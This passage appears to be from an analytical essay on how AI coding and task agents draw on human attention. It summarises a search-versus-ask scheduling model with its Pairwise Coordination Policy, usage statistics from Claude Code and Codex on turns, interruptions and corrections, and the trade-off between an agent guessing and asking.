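- Search: each search takes time and effort.
- Notification: sending a question disturbs the person, even if they never answer it.
- Answering: the person spends attention on a reply.

For each task, this gives

cost = w × periods until finished + c × searches + κ × questions sent + η × answers

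where w is the cost of one period's delay, c the cost of a search, κ (kappa) the notification cost and η (eta) the cost of an answer. The aim is to make the expected total for all tasks as low as possible.

The model's remaining parameters are three probabilities: that the requirement is in the records, that a search finds it if it is there, and that the person is available in a given period. Agents are not allowed to guess, so every agent eventually gets the right requirement, and only the time and effort this takes can differ. Under the value-of-information rule, by contrast, an agent weighs an interruption against a better result.

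### How many failed searches to allow

Suppose an agent has done all its other work and is searching the records for the one requirement it lacks. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the requirement. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure and about 4% after four.

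Wang and colleagues prove that the agent should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. That number depends on the penalty for sending a notification. In their example, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer and 0.1 for each search, and the person is available half the time.

| Notification cost | When to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
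| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

Each failure roughly doubles the notification cost needed to justify another search, since the next search is less likely to succeed.

Once the agent has asked, searching can't undo the notification, but a successful search would still save 3 units: 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait of two periods. A search uses only 0.1 units, so it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. The chance stays above that level until five searches have failed. An agent that asks immediately should therefore keep searching whenever the person is away, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

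For the sales report, the best time to ask would depend partly on how the question reaches the manager. The agent might as well ask immediately if the question appears silently in a list that the manager reads between meetings, but it should search several times first if asking would make the manager's phone ring during a negotiation.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, since it can make progress without an answer. Wang and colleagues show that it can have more. In their example, a single search settles whether the records contain the requirement, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The person is again available half the time. A period's delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. Their formulas give these expected costs:

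| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent that asks a person for a missing requirement can do its other work while it waits, whereas searching the records would take up that time. If the person replies during that period, the agent gets the requirement without delaying its other work. An agent with no other work would waste the time waiting, so it should search the records first.

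When the busy agent asks at once instead of searching first, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If it searches first, the person has to answer only when the search fails, which happens half the time. If it asks at once, the person is available to answer half the time. Otherwise the agent searches, and the person has to answer if the search fails, which again happens half the time.

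This is a lot of extra attention for a saving of 0.05, or 1.4% of the cost. By the same formulas, the saving disappears if the cost of an answer to the person is 1.2 instead of 1. An agent would need quite a precise estimate of what the manager's time is worth to justify asking early in a case like this, and it usually can't get one.

However, the tendency to ask more extends beyond one example. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

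#### Questions that an agent can withdraw

Asking at once makes sense for the busy agent only if it can keep searching afterwards. In some interfaces, an agent that asks a question stops looking for the requirement and waits for a reply. In the example, asking at once would then cost 4.00 and searching first 3.60, so the agent should search first.

Letting the agent withdraw its question lowers the total cost to 3.55 but again raises the chance of a human answer from 0.50 to 0.75. Finishing the tasks sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05, but notifications add 0.50 and answers add 0.25. Withdrawal doesn't usually increase the person's load, though. With repeated searches, it lowered the total cost in every setting but raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of them.

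The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the person's attention. An agent that asks about the time zone early and designs the page while it waits may serve the manager better than one that spends the afternoon searching old reports to avoid disturbing anyone.

### Which question to answer first

If several questions are waiting, the person has to choose an order. In 1956, W. E. Smith published a rule for such problems, which divides the loss from each minute of a job's delay by the time the job takes and puts the jobs with the highest ratios first. Suppose one question takes 10 minutes to answer and loses 4 points for every minute until it is answered, while another takes 2 minutes and loses 1 point a minute. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so the short question should go first even though it is less urgent. That order loses 50 points in total, and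 the reverse order loses 52.

Smith's rule works because swapping two neighbouring jobs doesn't affect the others. If a schedule breaks the rule somewhere, swapping the two jobs there lowers the cost. It is basic enough that Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues build a chapter of *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) around it.

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer takes one period, so under Smith's rule the person should answer the question on the most urgent task first. They prove that this order is best when all answers must come from the person and the agents have no other work.

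This order isn't always best when agents can search. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A might be the checkout page, which is urgent, but the coupon rule is probably on file. Task B might be the sales report, and task C a customer survey that can wait.

| Task | Cost of one period's delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
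| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and one search settles whether the records have the answer. Searches, notifications and answers cost very little. The lowest expected total cost depends on who gets the first answer:

| First answer goes to | Only A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only two tasks, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. B's agent searches in the meantime and probably finds nothing, but getting the answer one period later does little harm. When C is added, answering A first usually leaves both B and C needing the person. If the person answers B first, A's agent has a 75% chance of finding its own answer, which would leave the person free to answer C in the next period.

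The best order of A and B has reversed, though neither task has changed. A score calculated for each task separately would rank them the same way in both cases, so no such score can always give the best order.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses a score of this kind to assign operators to delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and stay stuck until an operator helps. Each robot's score, called its Whittle index, is the penalty for using an operator at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Operators help the robots with the highest indices. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, this method did at most about 13% worse than the best possible policy.

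Reversals like the one with A, B and C also seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues generated thousands of random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two clearly deserved an answer before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order under the best policy in only 0.8% of these sets. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough for most managers.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

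Finding the best policy exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, because the number of possible situations grows so fast. Related problems are hard even without uncertainty. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) considers robots that can finish alone but work faster when an operator takes control. It proves that scheduling this help is NP-hard even when all task times are known, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver needed about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and nearly five minutes for three robots with 15 each.

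Wang and colleagues instead propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy or PCP, which solves only problems with one or two tasks exactly. It works as follows:

1. For each task, calculate the lowest expected cost if it had a person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, calculate the lowest expected cost if the two shared one person.
3. Subtract the two separate costs from the shared cost. The difference is the pair's price of shared attention.
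4. Estimate the cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and all the pair prices.
5. In each period, compare the possible plans for who asks, who gets an answer, who searches and who works. Choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.
6. See what happens, and repeat from the new situation.

The loss from making one agent wait for the other is easiest to calculate when neither can do anything until it gets an answer. Suppose one task loses 4 units of value per period of delay, the other loses 1, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the loss is 2 units.

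In the example with three tasks, PCP correctly selects B for the person to answer first. After any answer at most two tasks remain, so its estimates of 7.36 for B and 7.65 for A are exact. Without the prices of shared attention, the same calculation gives 7.24 for B and 7.20 for A, and the person would wrongly answer A first.

#### What the guarantees cover

PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirements. When every remaining requirement has to come from the person, its result is at most twice the optimum. The actual gap seems to be much smaller, since the worst result in 180 test cases of this kind was 6% above the optimum.

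No comparable guarantee exists for cases where searches may still succeed, which are the cases that make coordination interesting. Wang and colleagues provide a way to check individual cases, but it takes about as much computing as finding the best policy.

Considering agents only in pairs can also hide a shortage of the person's time. Suppose 12 identical agents each have nine periods of work left, and the person can answer one question per period. Any two agents can get their answers in time, so every pair's price is zero, but the person can't serve all 12 within nine periods. PCP then rates starting to answer and waiting equally. Always waiting when plans tie would raise the total cost to 163, compared with the optimal 114. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having PCP break ties in favor of getting a question answered.

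### Tests on synthetic tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, and compared it with three simple rules. The first rule asks about the most urgent task first and never searches. The second also never searches, but asks in random order. Under the third, each agent finishes its other work, searches once, and asks if the search fails. They also tested PCP without the prices of shared attention, so that each agent's plan ignored the others.

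| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| PCP without attention prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

PCP saves 18% to 31% over the simple rules, mostly by making better decisions about each task separately. The version without prices doesn't account for the agents sharing a person, yet it comes within 1.24% of the optimum on average. Putting urgent questions first also roughly halves the excess cost of always asking.

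Coordination helps more when more agents rely on the same person. In simulations, the average saving from the attention prices grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Most people who run agents today report handling two to five at once, so they would probably gain little from coordination except in occasional bad cases.

### The procurement case study

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents carry out the tasks. Each agent used the model gpt-6.1-sol to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a maximum time, which the instructions didn't state. Its independent work was to pick out the current quotes from a list that included old ones and drafts, and calculate the total cost of each offer. A search returned six documents, at most one of which gave the binding limit. The others included drafts, superseded versions and suppliers' recommendations. A script played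 the person and always gave the correct limit.

Each setting had ten sets of four tasks. The table shows the average total costs.

| Person available | Cost of a search | PCP | PCP without attention prices | Always ask, most urgent first | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
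| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the best policy was to ask every question straight away. Agents that searched once before asking asked fewer questions but cost nearly twice as much, because they spent time searching when the person could have answered immediately.

The attention prices made a clear difference only when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. PCP then saved 11.2% on average compared with the version without prices. This average is imprecise because the results varied widely depending on when the person happened to be free, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

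The saving comes from searches that no agent would make for its own benefit. A search in this setting has a 24% chance of success and carries a penalty of 1.5. If no other agent is waiting for the person, success avoids an answer, which has a penalty of 0.5, and an average wait of four periods, which have a penalty of 1 each. The expected benefit is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than the penalty for searching. If a second agent is also waiting, success shortens its wait by four periods on average, and the expected benefit rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. Skill at searching is therefore worth more when agents share a person.

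The agents made no mistakes in quotes, calculations, searches or choices of supplier, so their competence wasn't a limit here, but the person's availability was. Under PCP, average costs were 60% to 67% lower when the person was always available than when they were available a quarter of the time, whereas the attention prices reduced the average cost by at most 14% in any setting. This supports the bottleneck argument's claim that better organisation doesn't remove the need for attention, but only for a task built so that the agents would succeed at everything else. The agents didn't have to notice that a requirement was missing, because the policy specified when to search and when to ask.

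### How realistic the assumptions are

PCP requires estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested PCP with wrong estimates, such as half the true chance that the answer is on file. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, although the worst case was 10.3% above it. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the version without attention prices did better on average.

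These errors are fairly modest, and an agent facing a new kind of task may have no sensible estimate. The test also didn't vary the costs of delay and attention, which may be even harder to estimate. The cost of an hour's delay may also change over time. If the sales report is for a noon meeting, finishing it at ten instead of eleven matters little, but finishing it at one makes it useless. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to some costs that change over time, so a simple order can still be optimal in some of these cases.

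The model probably overstates the need for human answers because it doesn't let agents guess. A real agent could act on its best guess and correct the report later if the manager objected. On the other hand, every answer and every successful search in the model is correct. In practice, an agent may find an outdated rule in the records, or the manager may answer hastily and change their mind after seeing the report.

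Real tasks often leave out several requirements. The sales report had four gaps, and the agent could ask about several of them together. Once the manager has remembered what the report is for, another question about it should take less attention than a question about the checkout page, but in the model every answer takes the same amount.

The person in the model never gets tired, so the twentieth answer takes no more effort than the first and is just as good. Robotics researchers have tried to relax this assumption. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen et al., 2022) treats the operator's fatigue or skill as a hidden state that the system must allow for. This led to better results than traditional models in a simulation and a computer game. *Multi-robot allocation of assistance from a shared uncertain operator* (Costen, Gautier et al., 2024) extends the idea to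 several robots that share an operator whose attention may vary. A similar system for AI agents might hold back a question late in the day, when the manager is more likely to answer carelessly.

The model also assumes that a manager's availability in one period is independent of the last. A manager is more likely to be in a meeting for two hours and then free for 15 minutes, which is long enough to answer several questions. Agents would then do best to have their questions ready when the meeting ends, and a search that would be wasteful while the manager is at their desk could be worthwhile during the meeting.

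## How much attention people give their agents in practice

In the model by Wang and colleagues, the person's only job is to answer questions. Records of real use suggest that people rarely do this. They give most of their attention to new instructions and to correcting what an agent has just done.

### Short turns and a few long ones

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, or how long it works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

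Turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from holiday and switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length is therefore a rough measure of autonomy. Using a faster model or splitting the work among several subagents also shortens turns, while an agent getting stuck lengthens them.

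More recent data are similar. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs between January and September 2026. Among the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

Turns this short leave little time for anything else. If an agent works for 45 seconds and then needs a minute of attention, the fan-out formula gives 1.75 agents, so one person can't keep even two agents fully busy.

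### One agent or five

Most people run one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues measured the largest number of Codex agents each user ran at once during the week before 11 June 2026. They included only agents in separate conversations whose turns overlapped by at least 30 seconds. They also recorded who used skills, which are saved instructions and tools that an agent can reuse.

| Codex users | Never ran agents at the same time | Used a skill that week |
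|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 63.9% | 25.7% |
| Business accounts | 67.4% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 96.2% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more agents running at some point in the week. Outside OpenAI, most users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. Most people therefore never reach the limit of three to five agents that heavy users describe.

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capabilities, people would use it in much the same way wherever it was available. OpenAI staff have no cap on their AI use, get training, and learn from colleagues who use agents all day. Even so, the median employee's agents ran for only 2.5 hours in total on 11 June. For the top 1%, the total was about 71 hours a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because agents running at the same time each add to it.

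Skills are one way to store answers that later agents would otherwise ask for, such as which time zone to use in sales reports. The share of Codex users who used any skill in a week rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. Some of these skills are general ones that come with Codex, such as image generation, so the figures don't show how many people had written down their own requirements.

In the Codex data, people also tend to start with their biggest request. In May 2026, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues think people ask for the broadest work first and then refine it. The refinements could be details the person forgot, preferences they formed on seeing the result, or repairs to poor work, and each would mean something different for the bottleneck argument. The data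 come from a small sample of personal accounts, and an AI model estimated the length of the tasks.

### Why agents stop

Anthropic's study comes closer to showing what agents need from people. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 completed turns by the reason it had stopped. The last column of this table gives an interpretation of each reason in terms of missing requirements.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What it lacked |
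|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Possibly a preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the program |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A requirement |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

These reasons add up to 92%, since Anthropic lists only the common ones.

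Only the 13% for vague requests is clearly due to underspecification. If every choice between approaches also depended on something the user wanted and hadn't said, the share would be 48%. The true figure is probably in between. A choice between a daily and a weekly chart depends on what the manager wants to see, but the manager is unlikely to have a view on two ways of storing the same orders, and a more confident agent would simply pick one. Some approvals also involve a real decision, such as whether the sales team may see customers' names.

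At least a third of the stops were for credentials, access or test results, which better tools and standing permissions could often supply.

The table can't include the gaps that Claude failed to notice, but some of them appear among the reasons people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, a category that combines what the user had left out with what Claude had got wrong. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

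Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted Claude Code more often (in 4.5% of turns) than it asked for clarification (in about 3%). The 3% may be too low, because Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only the questions Claude asked through a special tool. Anthropic had a model read each pause, so it could also have counted questions at the end of ordinary replies.

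### How people step in

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

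Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more input. The data cover only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Most correction happens after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that after about 46% of their prompts, users corrected Claude Code's work, rejected it or reported that it didn't work. Including interruptions raises the share to half of all prompts. The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it, and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

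A small AI model identified the pushback, and its labels matched those of human judges in only 79% of test cases. Its "correction" category combines missing context, misunderstandings and changes of mind, so it can't be used to measure how often the original request was at fault. The developers also chose to share their work, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

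Pushback didn't usually mean that a session had failed. The most common kind of user, which Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, kept the same goal throughout and made precise corrections to how the agent pursued it. These users seem to know what they want but to say much of it only when they see the agent do something different.

Some people interrupt before the agent has built anything. When Claude Code finishes a plan, it calls a tool to leave planning mode. These calls make up only 0.1% of agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Correcting the agent at that point takes little effort because there is no finished work to undo.

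Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and about twelve after one from an expert. An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the task, even if they can't program, such as an accountant who can say exactly which rules a script has to enforce.

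This suggests that agents do more autonomous work per minute of human attention when the person knows what is needed. But part of the result comes from how expertise was measured, because the model's ratings were based partly on how precisely people framed their instructions.

### Outside software

Much less is known about other kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' own systems, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions, which Anthropic considers an upper limit. The share was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones.

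Human involvement in a smaller share of actions doesn't mean that complex tasks need less attention. A person who approves the only action in a simple task is involved in 100% of its actions, while someone who spends an hour planning a task with 200 actions may be involved in very few of them.

Use of agents outside software development is growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of business users of Codex who aren't developers grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, from a low base. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often agents ask these users questions or how often the users correct them. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Lawyers may therefore be slower than programmers to stop approving each step.

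### Agents that wait

*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, the company's October 2026 study of its own staff, describes human attention as the new bottleneck. Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon and two colleagues drew on company records, surveys and 17 interviews. They found that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for new instructions, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*.

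That figure is weaker support for the bottleneck argument than it seems, because an agent that has finished its task is also waiting for new instructions. If the sales report is ready at ten and the manager reads it at noon, the agent has waited two hours and nothing has gone wrong. Waiting is a loss only if the agent has an unanswered question or could be doing other useful work.

By August 2026, agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as the employees. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research teams. Diario TI explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and counted subagents' hours separately. At six to one, that is 240 agent hours per person each week, more than a week contains, so agents must have done much of this work in parallel. The ratios don't measure how useful the work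 was.

Managing agents takes up a growing part of the working day. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In a staff survey described in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), 20% said their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". Employees also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before, which left them with less attention for their agents.

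One engineer compared supervising agents to looking after several children who all bring worries that demand equal attention. This is difficult partly because the agents' requests arrive unranked. Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026) explains that someone has to separate routine doubts from problems that justify interrupting other work, and that employees have built tools to avoid checking every result individually. Wang and colleagues' policy would automate this sorting.

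The press accounts disagree about how long non-technical staff would need to read everything their agents wrote. Diario TI reports more than half of each working week, while Infobae reports half a day a week.

### A rough estimate of one day

These figures can give only a rough estimate of how a regular Claude Code user divides a day's attention, because they come from different groups of people.

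Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, or four hours per working day. If agents wait for 80% of that time, as they do at Anthropic, they work for 48 minutes and wait for 3 hours and 12 minutes. The number of turns in those 48 minutes depends on the average turn length, which is far above the median because a few turns are long. In SWE-chat the average was 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing code and 6.3 minutes for prompts about writing it. The table therefore uses an assumed average of four minutes, and shows 45 seconds for comparison. It also uses SWE-chat's rates of questions and pushback, Anthropic's average of 2,400 words of output per turn, and an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute.

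| Estimate for one day | Turns average 4 minutes | Turns average 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 | 64 |
| Questions from the agent | Fewer than 1 | 2 |
| Interruptions by the user | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| Corrections, rejections and failure reports | 5 or 6 | 29 |
| Time needed to read all the output | 2 hours | 10 hours 40 minutes |

The first column is probably closer to the truth. A typical session has about four turns, so 12 turns a day would be three sessions, and 64 turns would be 16 sessions.

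In both columns, users push back about 15 times for every question the agent asks. Even if SWE-chat missed four-fifths of the questions, users would still push back three times per question. Reading everything would take at least two hours of the 3 hours and 12 minutes available, and the user also has to think, write the next instruction and perhaps do other work, so many people probably skim. Better timing of the agent's questions would save this user very little attention, while output that is shorter or easier to check could save a lot.

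The low number of questions doesn't mean the instructions were complete. In the experiments with deleted information, agents often failed to ask when they needed to, and such failures presumably caused some of the pushback.

### Do people hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If that is right, people could step in less often and lose little. But if people step in because the tasks need it, longer turns would mostly produce more work in the wrong direction.

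Anthropic first notes that the longest turns lengthened steadily and didn't jump when it released a new model. This suggests that users were slowly learning to trust abilities Claude already had. But they may equally have been learning to write better instructions, or giving Claude larger tasks.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released better models during those months, so Claude may have needed less help, and the drop doesn't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

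The third comparison is between turn length and METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours when the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, and an agent could well take 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

The Codex data provide better evidence of an overhang, since the model's capability can't explain why OpenAI staff run so many more agents than outsiders. But they show an overhang in the number of agents people run, not in how long each agent can go without correction. OpenAI staff may also have more work that divides easily, such as sets of experiments.

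The evidence that tasks need people is strongest for steering. Users pushed back about as often in September 2026 as in January, although agents had improved. If half of an agent's turns already draw a correction or an interruption, leaving it alone for longer would probably waste a lot of work. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) reports that more than half of 132 engineers and researchers could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were well defined and easy to check. One engineer blamed a "cold start problem", meaning that Claude lacked much of what the engineer knew about the team's code. The survey dates from August 2025, and people may delegate more now.

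Some tasks need a person because they are hard for the model, even when it has all the information it needs. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). A better model would need less human attention on such tasks.

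An experiment could separate these explanations. In real tasks, researchers would copy the agent's work at the moment the user wants to step in, then give one copy the user's message and let the other continue without it. The user would later judge both results without knowing which was which. If they were equally good, the intervention was unnecessary and there is an overhang. If the uninterrupted copy did worse, a stronger model could try the same task with the same records and no message. If the stronger model succeeded, the first agent had lacked skill. If it succeeded only after receiving the user's message, the user had supplied something the agent couldn't get elsewhere.

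An easier study could check whether each correction in SWE-chat contains information that was already in the code or earlier in the conversation. Corrections that repeat such information suggest that the agent didn't look, and the rest would give a first estimate of how much information only the user could have supplied.

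## Correcting finished work instead of answering questions

People who correct an agent after half of its turns may be using their attention sensibly. Agent work costs much less than a person's time, so an agent that doesn't know what the manager wants could guess, finish a draft and let the manager correct it. The manager can stay in the meeting and review the draft once, at the end, when they were going to read the report anyway. If this works for most missing requirements, they hardly limit what agents deliver, and the bottleneck argument fails.

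The OpenAI team that had Codex write a million lines of code takes roughly this approach, merging changes with few required checks because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team adds that this would be irresponsible where agents produced much less.

### Minutes spent asking and minutes spent correcting

Guessing saves the manager's attention when the manager can see a mistake at a glance and the agent can easily redo the work and undo any effects of its guess. It works especially well for preferences that people form only when they see a result, because they couldn't have answered a question about those preferences beforehand.

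A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. The manager will read the result once in any case. Guessing at a missing requirement adds

extra attention = v + p × (r + w)

where v is the time needed to verify the guess, p is the chance that it is wrong, r is the time needed to explain the correction, and w is the time needed to check the second version. Suppose that answering a question takes 4 minutes, including the time to recall the task. The other numbers are also invented.

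| Missing requirement | v | p | r | w | Guessing | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the sales report | 0 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time zone, not stated in the report | 10 | 30% | 1 | 10 | 13.3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time zone, stated at the top | 0.5 | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Whom a customer survey is for | 0 | 50% | 1 | 15 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

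Guessing works best for the layout. The manager sees immediately that the weeks should run down the page, says so, and glances at the new version. Even if the agent were certain to guess wrong, correcting the layout would take the manager only half as long as answering a question.

When the agent guesses the time zone, checking the guess takes the manager longer than answering a question would have. The manager has to compare Monday's total with another source to find out which time zone the agent used, and may not think to do so. But if the agent writes "Days end at midnight, Los Angeles time" above the first total, guessing becomes much better than asking, because the manager can easily see the guess, even though the agent knows no more about what the manager wants.

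In the survey example, a wrong early guess affects all the work that follows. The manager wanted to hear from people who had stopped buying, but the agent wrote 20 questions for current customers. The mistake is easy to spot, but almost all the questions have to be replaced, so the manager has to read a whole new questionnaire. With these numbers, the chance of a wrong guess must be below 25% for guessing to take less attention than asking. If the agent has already sent the survey to 2,000 customers, correcting the questionnaire won't undo that.

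Users can easily try an instruction, look at the result and adjust the instruction when results arrive in seconds, but Petridis and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical when results take hours or days. They suggest that an agent should show the user a rough draft of the outcome before it starts on the long version. For the survey, three sample questions might be enough to reveal that it targets the wrong audience.

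#### Three drafts to choose from

An agent can also make several guesses and deliver them all. Some of the experienced users in Petridis and colleagues' study already have competing agents work on the same problem, because they see little need to economize on the agents' time.

Extra drafts take time to review, though. Suppose the agent delivers three layouts of the sales report, and each extra one takes the manager a minute to look at. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Looking at the two extra layouts takes 2 minutes, and the possible correction adds an expected 0.06 × 2 minutes, for a total of about 2.1. That is less than the 4 minutes for a question but more than the expected 0.8 minutes for correcting a single draft. Three layouts are worthwhile mainly if the manager is likely to prefer one they wouldn't have thought of.

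The agent could write all three questionnaires and label them "current customers", "former customers" and "people who never bought". The manager could then choose in a minute and read only one, rather than spend another 30 minutes reading the other two. In effect, the agent asks a multiple-choice question after doing the work for every answer, so it doesn't interrupt the manager during the meeting, and the manager doesn't have to wait after choosing.

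#### How hard people find correcting

Studies of writing support both sides. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions by writing from scratch, by editing an AI's draft, or by telling the AI what to change. They found writing the most demanding and giving instructions the least. When they edited, they spent most of their effort searching long drafts for problems, and one doctor complained of "a maze of information". But the alternative in that study was to write the whole answer, which is much more work than telling an agent which time zone to use.

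Correcting a bad draft can take more effort than doing the work from scratch. Earlier research found that this was sometimes true of poor machine translations, according to *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026).

Guiding people before a draft is written can reduce the corrections they make afterwards. *StepWrite* (2025) tested a tool that helps people work out what they want to say, then drafts a message from their speech. They made an average of 1.5 edits to new messages and 0.8 to replies, fewer than with any other tool in the test. These counts exclude the effort people put in before the draft, so they don't show which method takes less attention overall.

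### Whether agents absorb a correction

Correcting an agent saves attention only if the agent applies the correction properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, an AI model wrote a flawed first request and a later message that fixed it by adding a missing detail, correcting a wrong one or withdrawing one that didn't belong. The agent started on the first request and received the message about 60% of the way through.

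Their counts give these success rates for two models from late 2025, judged by what the user finally wanted:

| The user's message | Opus 4.5, no message | Opus 4.5, with message | Sonnet 4.5, no message | Sonnet 4.5, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% | 55% | 13% | 44% |
| Corrects a detail | 2% | 54% | 4% | 41% |
| Withdraws a detail | 30% | 52% | 26% | 39% |

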